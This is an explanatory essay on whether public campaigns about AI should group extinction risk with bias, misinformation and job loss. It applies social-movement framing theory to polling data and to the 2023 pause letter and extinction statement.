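# Umbrella messages about AI harm: does grouping extinction risk with bias, misinformation and job loss widen support or blur the message?

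## What is an umbrella message about AI harm, and what would count as success?

An umbrella message about AI harm is a public message that presents several harms from artificial intelligence as one problem. A narrow message names only one harm. Campaigners who fear extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans (usually because people lose control of it), must either warn of that danger alone or group it with harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Prominent researchers signed both kinds of message in 2023. An open letter in March listed several harms, and a one-sentence statement in May named only extinction.

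Here are two invented messages with the same demand.

> AI companies release systems that no outsider has checked. A future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Call your senator and ask for a law that requires an independent safety test before every release.

> AI companies release systems that no outsider has checked. Their systems already turn down job applicants because of race, spread false news and put people out of work, and a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Call your senator and ask for a law that requires an independent safety test before every release.

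Only the middle sentence differs, but more listeners will recognize something from their own lives in the four-harm message. It also gives them more people to blame, because the employer who bought the hiring software and the propagandist who ordered the false stories now share responsibility with the AI company. However, the demand fits the four harms less well. An independent tester might catch a biased hiring program or a system that evades its operators, but no safety test would save a clerk's job, because the system that replaces her may work perfectly. Someone who joined the campaign over lost jobs could fairly ask what the law would do for him.

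Three of the four harms in that message are present harms, meaning harms that people already attribute to AI in use. The usual ones are biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and campaigners often add injury to children. Job loss is harder to classify because it is also a forecast. A translator whose clients have switched to software has suffered a present harm. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was making a prediction when he said he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and his own job gone. Gallup measured a similar fear among people who are still employed. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more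 than a year earlier. So when a campaigner includes "lost jobs" in a list of established facts, listeners may take it as one more claim about the future.

### Frames and their three tasks

The two messages differ in what sociologists call their frame, an interpretation of what a problem is, who or what causes it, and what people should do about it. The idea comes from Erving Goffman, who in 1974 described frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people recognise and label what happens around them. An applicant rejected by a hiring program might blame bad luck, faulty software or racial discrimination, and she will act differently depending on which explanation she settles on.

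Goffman's idea was about everyday life. In the 1980s, David Snow and Robert Benford adapted it to social movements, whose members construct frames on purpose and argue over them. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research that followed. It describes a movement's frame as a simplified view of the world, meant to win over supporters and bystanders and discourage opponents, and identifies three tasks for the activists who build one.

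The first is diagnosis: activists identify the problem and assign the blame. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about what caused it. Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose member groups all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over its main cause. The causes they proposed included moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism and the Soviet Union. Ordinary listeners can be just as unsure about whom to blame. When Bert Klandermans and colleagues surveyed Dutch farmers, they found people who blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

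The next element is prognosis, the proposed remedy and the plan for getting it. Benford and Snow cite some research in which the diagnosis narrowed the range of remedies that seemed reasonable, though they treat the matter as open. If diagnosis does have this effect, choosing a remedy is harder for an umbrella message than for a narrow one, because four diagnoses point towards four sets of remedies. The campaigner must either find a demand that answers them all or accept that it will answer some of them poorly. The phrase "systems that no outsider has checked" in the invented messages is meant to name a common cause that would justify a single remedy.

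The last task is motivation, or giving people a reason to act. Benford found that the disarmament movement gave four kinds of reason: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and acting was a duty. Movements can also link, sharpen, widen or replace a frame to reach new supporters, but the resulting frame still has to perform these three tasks.

### Message clarity

For the purpose of comparing umbrella and narrow messages, a message is clear if a listener can say afterwards what the danger is and what the speaker is asking for. A message can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes an example, a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published in May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside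 pandemics and nuclear war. A listener can easily repeat the danger but would find it much harder to say what a voter should ask a senator to do about it. A narrow message can therefore be unclear, and an umbrella message could be clear if listeners remember both its common cause and its demand.

Clarity is also separate from persuasion. A listener may be able to repeat the extinction message word for word and still think it absurd. Another may agree with the four-harm message but remember only that AI is taking jobs. The second listener is an ally of some sort, but he doesn't remember the testing law the campaigner wanted.

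### Six outcomes

"Did the message work?" has at least six answers, depending on what a researcher measures.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief in a risk | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? |
| Worry | How concerned are you about that? |
| Salience (how high people rank the issue among problems they want dealt with) | Which of these issues matters most to you? |
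| Support for a policy | Do you favour a law that requires independent safety tests? |
| Willingness to act | Will you call your senator or sign this petition? |
| Recall of the demand | What did the speaker ask for? |

In American polls from autumn 2026, more people worried about AI threatening human survival than saw a high risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH, in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, reported an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The samples and questions differ, so subtracting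 33% from 73% would not measure the gap between belief and worry. But a person can reasonably think extinction unlikely and still worry about it, given what is at stake. Campaigners will conclude that extinction is a weak subject next to jobs if they go by belief, or that most of the public is already concerned if they go by worry.

People can also support AI policies without worrying about catastrophe. In the first of two rounds of research described in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the message-testing firm Engagious found that respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks. The same script failed to make a plausible case for that worry because it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and these convinced liberals more than conservatives. The campaign therefore fell short on worry about catastrophe,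 although it had little left to do to win support for the policies. High existing support also makes messages harder to compare. When 86% already support independent safety standards, as Quinnipiac found, even an excellent message can add only a few points.

An experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* measured people's forecasts about automation separately from their worry and their policy views. In March 2024, researchers randomly assigned respondents to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date at all. They then asked respondents when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, how confident they were in those estimates, how much they worried, and which policies they supported, including limits on automation. Even people who read that it could happen soon did not worry much about losing their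 jobs. Anil Menon, a professor, called Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn". The result is a warning that people can take in a forecast without feeling threatened by it, although the survey is old for this subject and Gallup's seven-point rise suggests that some workers have since grown more anxious.

Polls overstate salience more easily than any other outcome, because respondents who rate one issue at a time can call everything important. In the AP-NORC survey that the Los Angeles Times reported, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said so of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. In July 2023, YouGov presented the wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70% agreed with it. Here too, respondents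 could agree without ranking any other problem lower.

Concern about AI looks weaker when compared with other concerns. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of Americans are very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 73% for the price of food and consumer goods and 74% for the price of petrol and energy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in that November's midterm elections, but not the most crucial issue. Data centres are also a local and physical grievance, so this result is weak evidence of how voters rank AI's other harms, and weaker evidence of how they rank extinction risk.

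Benford and Snow distinguish winning people's agreement from getting them to act, which they describe as moving them "from the balcony to the barricades". Researchers can measure willingness to act by asking about intentions, or by offering a real petition and counting signatures. The count deserves more trust because signing takes at least a little effort. An ordinary opinion poll cannot measure whether people remember the demand, because its respondents have not heard the message. Recall matters because people who are ready to act but have forgotten the demand may act for something else.

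Many comparisons of AI messages test one harm against another. In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) ranked jobs and children as the themes most likely to mobilise people and existential risk as the least likely. Campaigners can use this ranking to choose a single theme, but finding out whether jobs and extinction do better together than apart requires testing a message that includes both.

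A message can improve one outcome and worsen another. Activists in the disarmament movement, for example, stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, and Benford found that this talk weakened their own belief that they could make a difference. They kept going by appealing to a duty to act whether or not it worked. Benford studied people who were already committed, and did not measure how the same words affected first-time listeners. Theusch, the truck driver, expressed a similar helplessness about AI. He moved in conversation from self-driving trucks to the film *Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He would count as worried in a poll, but campaign organisers would struggle to get him to a meeting. He felt helpless about his job as well as the robots, so adding job loss to an extinction warning would not necessarily make him feel more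 able to act.

### Two groups with different fears

The people who warn about AI mostly belong to one of two groups, AI safety and AI ethics, which disagree about which harms deserve attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than humans could destroy humanity, and to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing such disasters as a moral priority. AI ethics researchers study present harms, focusing on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. They attribute failures to institutions that build old inequalities into software, whereas a safety researcher might blame a badly specified goal. Some of them hold that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is hurting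 now. A complaint about AI ethics is that its calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

In research the two groups mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other side. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. A technical paper could be classed as disengaged simply because it kept to its subject, so the figure is better evidence that the groups work separately than that they are feuding. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a continuing struggle over scarce attention, public awareness and funding, and a public message about AI is an attempt to win all three.

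This is why the four-harm message can offend people who agree with every word of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that groups who set their differences aside can form broad coalitions and face regulators together, but they warn that one side may use the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own priorities. An ethics researcher who reads about biased hiring in an extinction campaigner's leaflet may suspect that the campaigner will lose interest in hiring once the testing law has passed. The campaigner, in turn, fears that legislators will respond with a law on hiring software and consider the matter closed. A message that raised worry, policy support and willingness to act could lead to either law, and each group would consider one of those laws a failure.

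## How do movements connect one grievance to another?

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes four ways a movement can win supporters. An extinction campaigner who wants office clerks to support an AI testing law could use any of them. He can look for clerks who already want outsiders to test AI systems (frame bridging), appeal to something clerks believe (frame amplification), widen what his own organisation stands for (frame extension), or try to change clerks' idea of what threatens their jobs (frame transformation).

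Snow and colleagues call all four frame alignment, which means bringing a person's interests, values and beliefs into line with an organisation's activities, goals and ideology. They drew on field research in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements, and argued that nobody takes part in a movement, however casually, without some kind of alignment. But alignment may not be enough, since the clerk could agree with everything in the campaigner's leaflet and still stay at home.

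Alignment can involve different messages for different audiences. *Aligning Hare Krishna* (Rochford, 2018) describes how members of that religious movement in the United States tried to fit its practices, goals and beliefs to the outlook of political activists, hippies and Hindus, who presumably wanted different things from it. An AI campaign could likewise talk to truck drivers about jobs and to parents about children in separate leaflets, although the audiences can compare what it tells them.

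### The four processes

Bridging links two or more compatible frames that have no organisational connection. Benford and Snow write that a movement can do this with other movements or with individuals who already agree with it but whom nobody has organised. West German activists did the first in the late 1980s, when they linked their campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

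Most Americans fit the second description on AI, since they already support independent safety standards. A group that wants them to phone a senator has to find them and give them a reason to call, but it doesn't have to change their minds about the policy. Benford and Snow suspected that bridging was among the most common strategies, though they knew of little systematic research on it.

Amplification clarifies or strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. Slogans such as "We Shall Overcome" and "Homeless, Not Helpless" do this. Benford and Snow think amplification matters especially to stigmatized movements. Their example is white separatists who spoke of "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation" to make white supremacy sound respectable.

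People who warn that AI could cause extinction have an image problem because their claim sounds like a film plot. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement placed this risk beside pandemics and nuclear war, which most listeners already thought governments should prevent. It drew on that belief to support a less familiar claim about AI.

Amplification can also connect separate grievances. Benford and Snow point out that an issue or phrase activists stress can become a peg for other events. In the invented four-harm message, the peg was "systems that no outsider has checked", which fit biased hiring and loss of control fairly well but job loss badly.

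In extension, a movement presents its interests as reaching beyond its main aim to include concerns it presumes matter to potential supporters. Benford and Snow cite a campaign in Ontario for public funding of separate religious schools. The activists presented religion as a culture in need of protection, which suited a province where multiculturalism had growing political support. They also argued that parents should be free to choose between secular and religious schools. The campaign could then appeal both to people who cared about minority cultures and to people who cared about individual choice, since funding the schools would satisfy both groups.

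*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages and ranked jobs and children above existential risk as themes for mobilising people. If an extinction group responded by announcing that it now defended workers and children too, it would be extending its frame, since it would have picked these concerns because possible supporters held them. But unlike the Ontario campaigners, it would not have a single demand that answered every concern.

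Transformation replaces an old understanding of a problem with a new one. Benford and Snow describe a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape, particularly within an African American community. Its members offered their own diagnosis of sexual assault and supported it with FBI statistics and social science. They could not rely on their audience's existing beliefs, because they wanted to change some of them.

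AI ethics researchers attempt something similar when they attribute biased software to institutions that build old inequalities into it. An employer who considers his hiring program's biased rejections a technical fault will ask the supplier to fix it. If he accepts the researchers' explanation, he has to examine his own past hiring, since the program may have learned from it. An extinction warning also requires transformation from anyone who thinks of AI as a tool, because they don't expect a tool to escape its owner's control. The same listener may need no new ideas to understand that AI could take his job. The parts of an umbrella message can therefore require very different amounts of rethinking.

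Movements can use all four processes together. *Soc 924*, a graduate reading list, summarises Hank Johnston's study of the Catalan opposition to Franco. Catholics, Marxists, and people of different classes and ethnic groups broadly united there as the four processes converged on a master frame, a general frame that several movements can use.

### A test for bridging and extension

Bridging and extension are easy to confuse because both can put job loss and extinction on the same poster. Comparing an organisation's stated purpose before and after the change distinguishes them. An organisation that builds a bridge keeps its stated purpose and links up with people who already hold a compatible frame, while one that extends its frame broadens its stated purpose.

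Here are two invented announcements from a group that has until now campaigned only against extinction risk.

> We work to prevent human extinction from AI, and the truck drivers' union works to protect its members' jobs. We both believe no AI system should go on sale before an outsider has tested it, and today we are together asking the Senate for a law requiring that test.

> We work to prevent human extinction and mass unemployment from AI. Today we ask the Senate for independent safety tests and for wage insurance for every driver who loses a job to software.

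The first is bridging. The drivers remain a union and the campaigners an extinction group, but a belief about testing that both already held connects them. Fear of AI alone would not have been enough. If the union wanted driverless trucks off the road even after they passed every test, its frame would conflict with the campaigners' on testing.

The second announcement is extension because the group has given itself a new purpose. The definition concerns how a movement depicts its interests, so the announcement would still be extension if the group had dropped the wage insurance and hired nobody who understood employment. In that case, a driver who took the announcement at face value could ask to speak to the person who works on jobs and find that there isn't one.

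The test works the same way for a group that fights biased hiring software and wants to add loss of control over AI to its concerns. It would be bridging if it joined a group concerned with extinction risk to ask for outside audits, which both might already favour because they think AI companies escape scrutiny. If it declared that its mission now included keeping advanced AI under human control, it would be extending its frame.

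However, the phrase "loss of control" can mislead an observer. A bias campaigner who says that people have lost control of decisions about their own lives may mean that a rejected applicant can't find out why a program turned her down or appeal to a person who could overrule it. The phrase then amplifies the campaign's original concern with accountability, rather than adding a concern about machines that evade their operators.

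Extinction groups and bias groups would probably extend their frames for different reasons. An extinction group can expect to gain members by adding job loss, since far more Americans see a high risk of lost jobs than of extinction. A bias group that added extinction would be taking on the less widely believed danger. It might do so for money, because some donors care most about catastrophe, and Benford and Snow include acquiring resources among the purposes for which movements align their frames.

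An umbrella message can come from either frame extension or frame bridging. If a group focused on extinction risk publishes a leaflet about all four harms in its own name, it is extending its frame. If four organisations, each focused on a different harm, sign the same leaflet, they are bridging their frames, and none of them has to claim expertise in the other three subjects. Readers can't tell which has happened from the text alone. To classify the open letter of March 2023, for example, they would need to know what its organisers said they stood for beforehand.

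### What extension can gain and cost

The theoretical case for a wide frame comes from Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns. According to Benford and Snow, Gerhards and Rucht hypothesised that a frame covering more problems can address more social groups and so mobilise more people. They added a condition that people must be able to see a plausible connection between the problems, so much depends on the message writer's skill. Benford and Snow say that activists seldom need new material to build a frame, because its novelty comes from how they connect known events and experiences.

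AI harms are easier to connect plausibly through their causes than through their remedies. Companies compete to release systems quickly, and a listener can believe that this haste produces biased hiring programs and, one day, a system that nobody can stop. The listener may also blame haste for job loss, but a slow and careful company could replace just as many clerks. Campaigners who want to include job loss might therefore do better with a different cause, such as the power of a few companies to make decisions that affect everyone else. That would change the message and might require a different law.

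Benford and Snow report that one drawback of extension was more disputes inside movements over ideological purity, efficiency and "turf". All three could easily arise in an AI coalition. A member who joined to prevent extinction may feel that the group has abandoned its cause by campaigning about wages. Another may not object to the campaign but resent that the group's only policy expert spent a month on wage insurance while the testing bill sat in committee. The union may ask why a group with no working drivers is speaking for drivers. Bridging avoids some of these disputes because each organisation keeps its own subject, though allies still have to agree on what to ask for.

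Leaders who extend a movement's frame can also lose control of its message. Benford and Snow describe cases in which supporters widened the frame in a direction that the leaders found unpalatable, and the movement became unstable. Market and political institutions can also push an organisation to take up new concerns. So if an extinction group recruits thousands of people over job loss, its leaders may not be able to decide what the group says next year, because the new members may reasonably think that job loss is the more urgent problem.

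However, Benford and Snow also cite research that found internal disputes over a movement's frame both harmful and helpful to the organisations involved. Refusing every new concern is also risky for a campaign. According to *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, audiences may dismiss a frame tied to too few of their values, but stretching it over too many can also cause problems. This advice is sensible, but it gives campaigners no way to tell in advance how many values are too many.

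### Benford's criticism of framing research

The theory has trouble predicting such things partly because of how researchers developed it. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) complained that he and his colleagues tended to start with a successful mobilisation, identify the frames the activists had used, and assume that those frames had helped cause the success. Benford, who had introduced frame alignment with three others eleven years earlier, also conceded that the field had failed to show that frames affect mobilisation at all.

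Suppose a group campaigning on extinction risk adds job loss to its message and doubles its membership within a year. A researcher who studies the group because it grew may credit the wider message. But if employers also laid off thousands of clerks that year, a group that never mentioned jobs might have doubled too. To learn whether the wider message helped, the researcher would need to examine groups that kept a narrow message and groups that widened theirs but gained no members. Benford called such failures negative cases and noted that the field lacked studies of them.

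The claim that people never participate without alignment has the same weakness. Studying people who joined can test this claim, since a single unaligned member would count against it, but only if the researcher decides in advance what would count as a lack of alignment. Otherwise, she can nearly always find some value that a member shares with the organisation.

Benford also found that researchers had produced "essentially no operational definitions", meaning rules precise enough for someone else to apply and test. He quoted the sociologist William Gamson, who had asked in 1975 whether one could teach frame analysis to "a conscientious clod", as one can teach an ordinary student to collect survey data. Researchers had instead kept naming frames, and Benford listed dozens of them, including the killer drunk, wild boys and feuding neighbors frames. He said that the word "frame" had become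 a cliché.

AI messages can also be hard to classify. The May 2023 statement appeared above as an example of amplification because it appealed to an existing belief that governments should prevent catastrophes. Another reader could call it transformation, because it is meant to make people see AI as a hazard like a virus instead of a product. Both readings are reasonable, and the right one may depend on the listener. A researcher could settle the matter only by asking people what they think about AI before and after they read the statement.

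Three years after the critique, Benford and Snow still found that studies of contests between movements and their opponents tended to imply, circularly, that the winners had used the most resonant frames, meaning those that seemed most credible and relevant to the people who heard them. But they could also point to a better kind of study, in which Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 organisations that campaigned for homeless people in eight American cities and identified six combinations of conditions that led to results. A robust diagnosis, a robust remedy or both appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, none of which appeared in more than three.

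*The Role of Ideas* illustrates what Cress and Snow meant by a weak frame. In its example, an organisation names "homelessness" as the problem and blames "the government". A stronger frame would name the conditions in shelters and call on the people who run the shelters to improve them. "AI harms people and the government must act" resembles the weak frame. However, an umbrella message can be specific about each harm, and the comparison of homeless organisations did not test how many problems a frame should cover. Benford and Snow also warned that one study could not settle how important framing is for movements in general.

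Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, used surveys of more than 5,000 people at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare their reasons for coming with the frames of the organisations behind the protests. Frames about everyday experience matched the demonstrators' reasons more often than abstract or technical ones did. This answers part of Benford's complaint, because it is evidence of what protesters themselves thought. But everyone surveyed had already come to a demonstration, so the surveys can't show how the same frames affected people who stayed away.

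*Scope Mismatch* (2021) is closer to the comparison that Benford wanted. It examines campaigns against American military sites that used similar bridging strategies but grew into movements of different sizes. Some movements describe their cause in international terms but remain local. Scholars generally agree that bridging helps movements expand, but since similar strategies can have such different results, a coalition of AI groups can't use the breadth of its message to predict how many people will turn up.

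For AI campaigns, the four processes are more useful for describing choices than for predicting their results. An extinction group can use them to recognize when what it sees as only building alliances is about to change its stated purpose, and to anticipate which arguments will arise among its members. It can't use them to determine whether adding job loss to its message will attract more people than it drives away. To learn that, the group would have to record whom it expects to gain before the launch, randomly assign people to receive either the narrow or the umbrella message, and count how many recipients of each did nothing.

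## Why did the two open letters of 2023 name AI harms so differently?

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are both non-profits that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, and some researchers signed both of their letters. But the letters had different aims. The Institute wanted AI companies to stop training larger systems for six months, and it gave several reasons for stopping. The Center wanted experts to admit publicly that they took extinction risk seriously, so it asked them to sign a sentence about little else.

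| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Harms named | Propaganda, the end of all jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction |
| Demand | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk a global priority |
| Well-known signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
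| Stated purpose | Gain time for safety rules and better government of AI | Make the worst risks easier to discuss and show how many experts fear them |

### Four questions and a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bases its case for a pause on four questions that begin "Should we". The first is about letting machines fill the media with "propaganda and untruth", and the second is about automating every job, including the satisfying ones. The third is about building nonhuman minds that could outsmart and replace people, and the fourth is about risking the loss of human control over civilisation.

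The questions begin with familiar harms and end with strange ones. Readers in 2023 had seen false stories online and could picture a machine doing their work, but most of them knew of machines replacing humanity only from films. A reader could therefore agree about propaganda before reaching the claims that were hardest to accept.

However, even the familiar harms appear in an extreme form. The question about work, for example, concerns a future in which nobody has a job, rather than the jobs people had already lost. Biased decisions and injury to children are missing from the questions. The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter, although the question about minds that replace us comes close. The letter is an umbrella message, but it is mostly about future harms.

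The questions also leave open who is to blame, since "we" could mean AI companies, governments or everyone. The surrounding text more clearly blames companies for moving too fast. It describes AI laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators can't understand or reliably control, and it objects to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. The proposed remedy is to make the companies stop for a while.

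A pause suits the last two questions better than the first two. It would delay the arrival of a system that might escape control, but it would not stop a propagandist from using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model and already on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) confirmed that the pause would not cover systems already on the market.

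The Institute also addressed other worries near the end of its letter, where it called for seven further measures, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Readers who stopped early would have missed these measures. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* mentioned only the pause when it summarised the letter's demand.

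By the test that separates bridging from extension, the letter looks more like extension. The Institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories saw it only when the Institute asked them to sign. The Institute describes its work as steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", but in this letter it spoke about jobs and propaganda in its own name. These subjects were not entirely new to it, because it had already supported rules against misleading claims about AI.

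The wide list did attract people who cared little about extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 contributed. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but many worried more about problems such as misinformation, phishing and people's attachment to chatbots. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

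These interviews are the best evidence that the pause letter widened support among experts, but they cover only people who signed and then chose to reply, so they don't show how many researchers the talk of nonhuman minds put off. They also make the signatures hard to interpret, because if people who rejected most of the letter signed it to attract attention to AI, the long list of names isn't evidence that they agreed about what was wrong.

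### Why the May statement was so short

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has 22 words and proposes no remedy. A short preamble explains why. People were discussing a "broad spectrum" of AI risks, the Center wrote, but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. It hoped to open up discussion of those severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried.

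David Krueger, a machine learning professor who says he initiated the statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, similarly called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

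A narrow message is well suited to breaking the taboo on discussing extinction risk. A researcher who signs a list of ten harms can tell a sceptical colleague that he signed because of misinformation, which leaves the taboo in place. He would find it much harder to explain away signing a sentence about extinction.

Signatories understood the one-sentence statement on extinction risk differently. Days after signing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction at all. He had taken the statement to mean that AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him. In a Michigan Public (2023) interview about the statement, Scott Niekum, a computer scientist who signed both letters, described threats ranging from near-term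 effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe. A narrow message therefore does not guarantee that its supporters agree on the harm.

Hendrycks also told Roose that the statement was short because the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". When that happens, he said, "it dilutes the message". He was talking about remedies and did not say that mentioning bias or lost jobs would weaken a warning about extinction, though campaigners could easily quote him as an argument against umbrella messages. Harms were part of his reasoning too, since according to Roose he also wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of specific risks. But his aim there was to avoid disputes among possible signatories, and that doesn't show how strongly a longer list would persuade the public.

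Elsewhere, Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety named several harms themselves. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published the same day, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. A week later, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* added bias, cyberattacks and weaponization, and argued that different risks can share a remedy. Its example was a proposal by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability could cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons. The Center said it supported several such proposals from AI ethics researchers and hoped to build a broad coalition.

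This was frame bridging, or at least an offer of it. The Center could back another group's proposal on liability without becoming a copyright campaign. But far fewer people would have seen the offer than the statement. Roose quoted the 22 words in full and none of the preamble, though DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long. If an organisation keeps its slogan narrow and puts the other harms in a newsletter, the public will probably hear only the slogan.

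The May sentence's lack of a remedy also affected who could sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none of them could easily have endorsed the pause letter while his company went on training larger models. Because the May sentence required nothing of them, the Center gained three famous signatories, but critics also had grounds for suspicion.

### Why naming misinformation and jobs did not satisfy the critics

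The first work cited in the pause letter was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, rebuked the letter in a statement that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published on 31 March. They wrote that harm from AI follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", that talk of powerful digital minds hides those people, and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

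In the propaganda question, for example, machines flood the information channels. Gebru and her co-authors worried about synthetic media too, but they blamed the companies that release systems to produce it without documenting the training data or taking responsibility for the output. They therefore wanted laws that enforce transparency, hold builders accountable and protect workers. They also wanted the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants subject to automated border controls, to have a say in the decisions.

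The critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The Institute had asked for liability and watermarks, and the critics said they agreed with the watermarks and had proposed something similar in 2021. Their stronger complaint was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures. The Institute opened the letter with uncontrollable minds and left these sensible remedies until the second-to-last paragraph, so it couldn't expect much credit for them.

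In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the letter's question about each one focused on a speculative version of the harm rather than one that was already hurting people.

On misinformation, they argued that the hard part of a propaganda campaign had always been getting people to see false stories, not writing them. They were more worried about ordinary users who trust a chatbot's answers too much. CNET, a technology news site, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The errors came from hasty use of a tool that produces plausible sentences, with no propagandist involved.

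On work, they doubted that the models of early 2023 could replace everyone, since passing an exam designed for humans is weak evidence that a model can do a job. They pointed instead to artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and to workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. On safety, they worried that hackers could trick a chatbot-based assistant into revealing someone's personal data, a weakness existing models already had.

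Each of these harms needs a remedy other than a pause. The worker on two dollars an hour is harmed by his contract, which would be the same if no company ever trained a larger model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and regulating AI products through safety and consumer protection law. They also thought a pause would fail to achieve its own aim, because models were becoming cheap to build and small enough to run on a laptop.

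The letter's signatories and its critics could use the same words, "misinformation" and "jobs", for different problems. In Benford and Snow's terms, their frames had the same topic but different diagnoses. A halt is a reasonable answer if the cause is speed, but it doesn't address the cause if companies are profiting from other people's work and do not have to answer for their products. Both sides blamed a corporate race and rejected rule by unelected technology leaders. But the critics regarded the race as a series of business decisions that the law should change, while the signatories asked mainly for a delay.

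An extinction campaigner who wants these critics as allies therefore gains little by adding another harm to a list. He would have to say who is responsible for the harm and ask for a remedy that deals with them, and he might have to put that remedy first. Even then he might fail, because the critics also objected to the Institute itself. Gebru and her co-authors called it longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and they considered that ideology dangerous. Reuters reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Institute, and Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the Institute's supporters.

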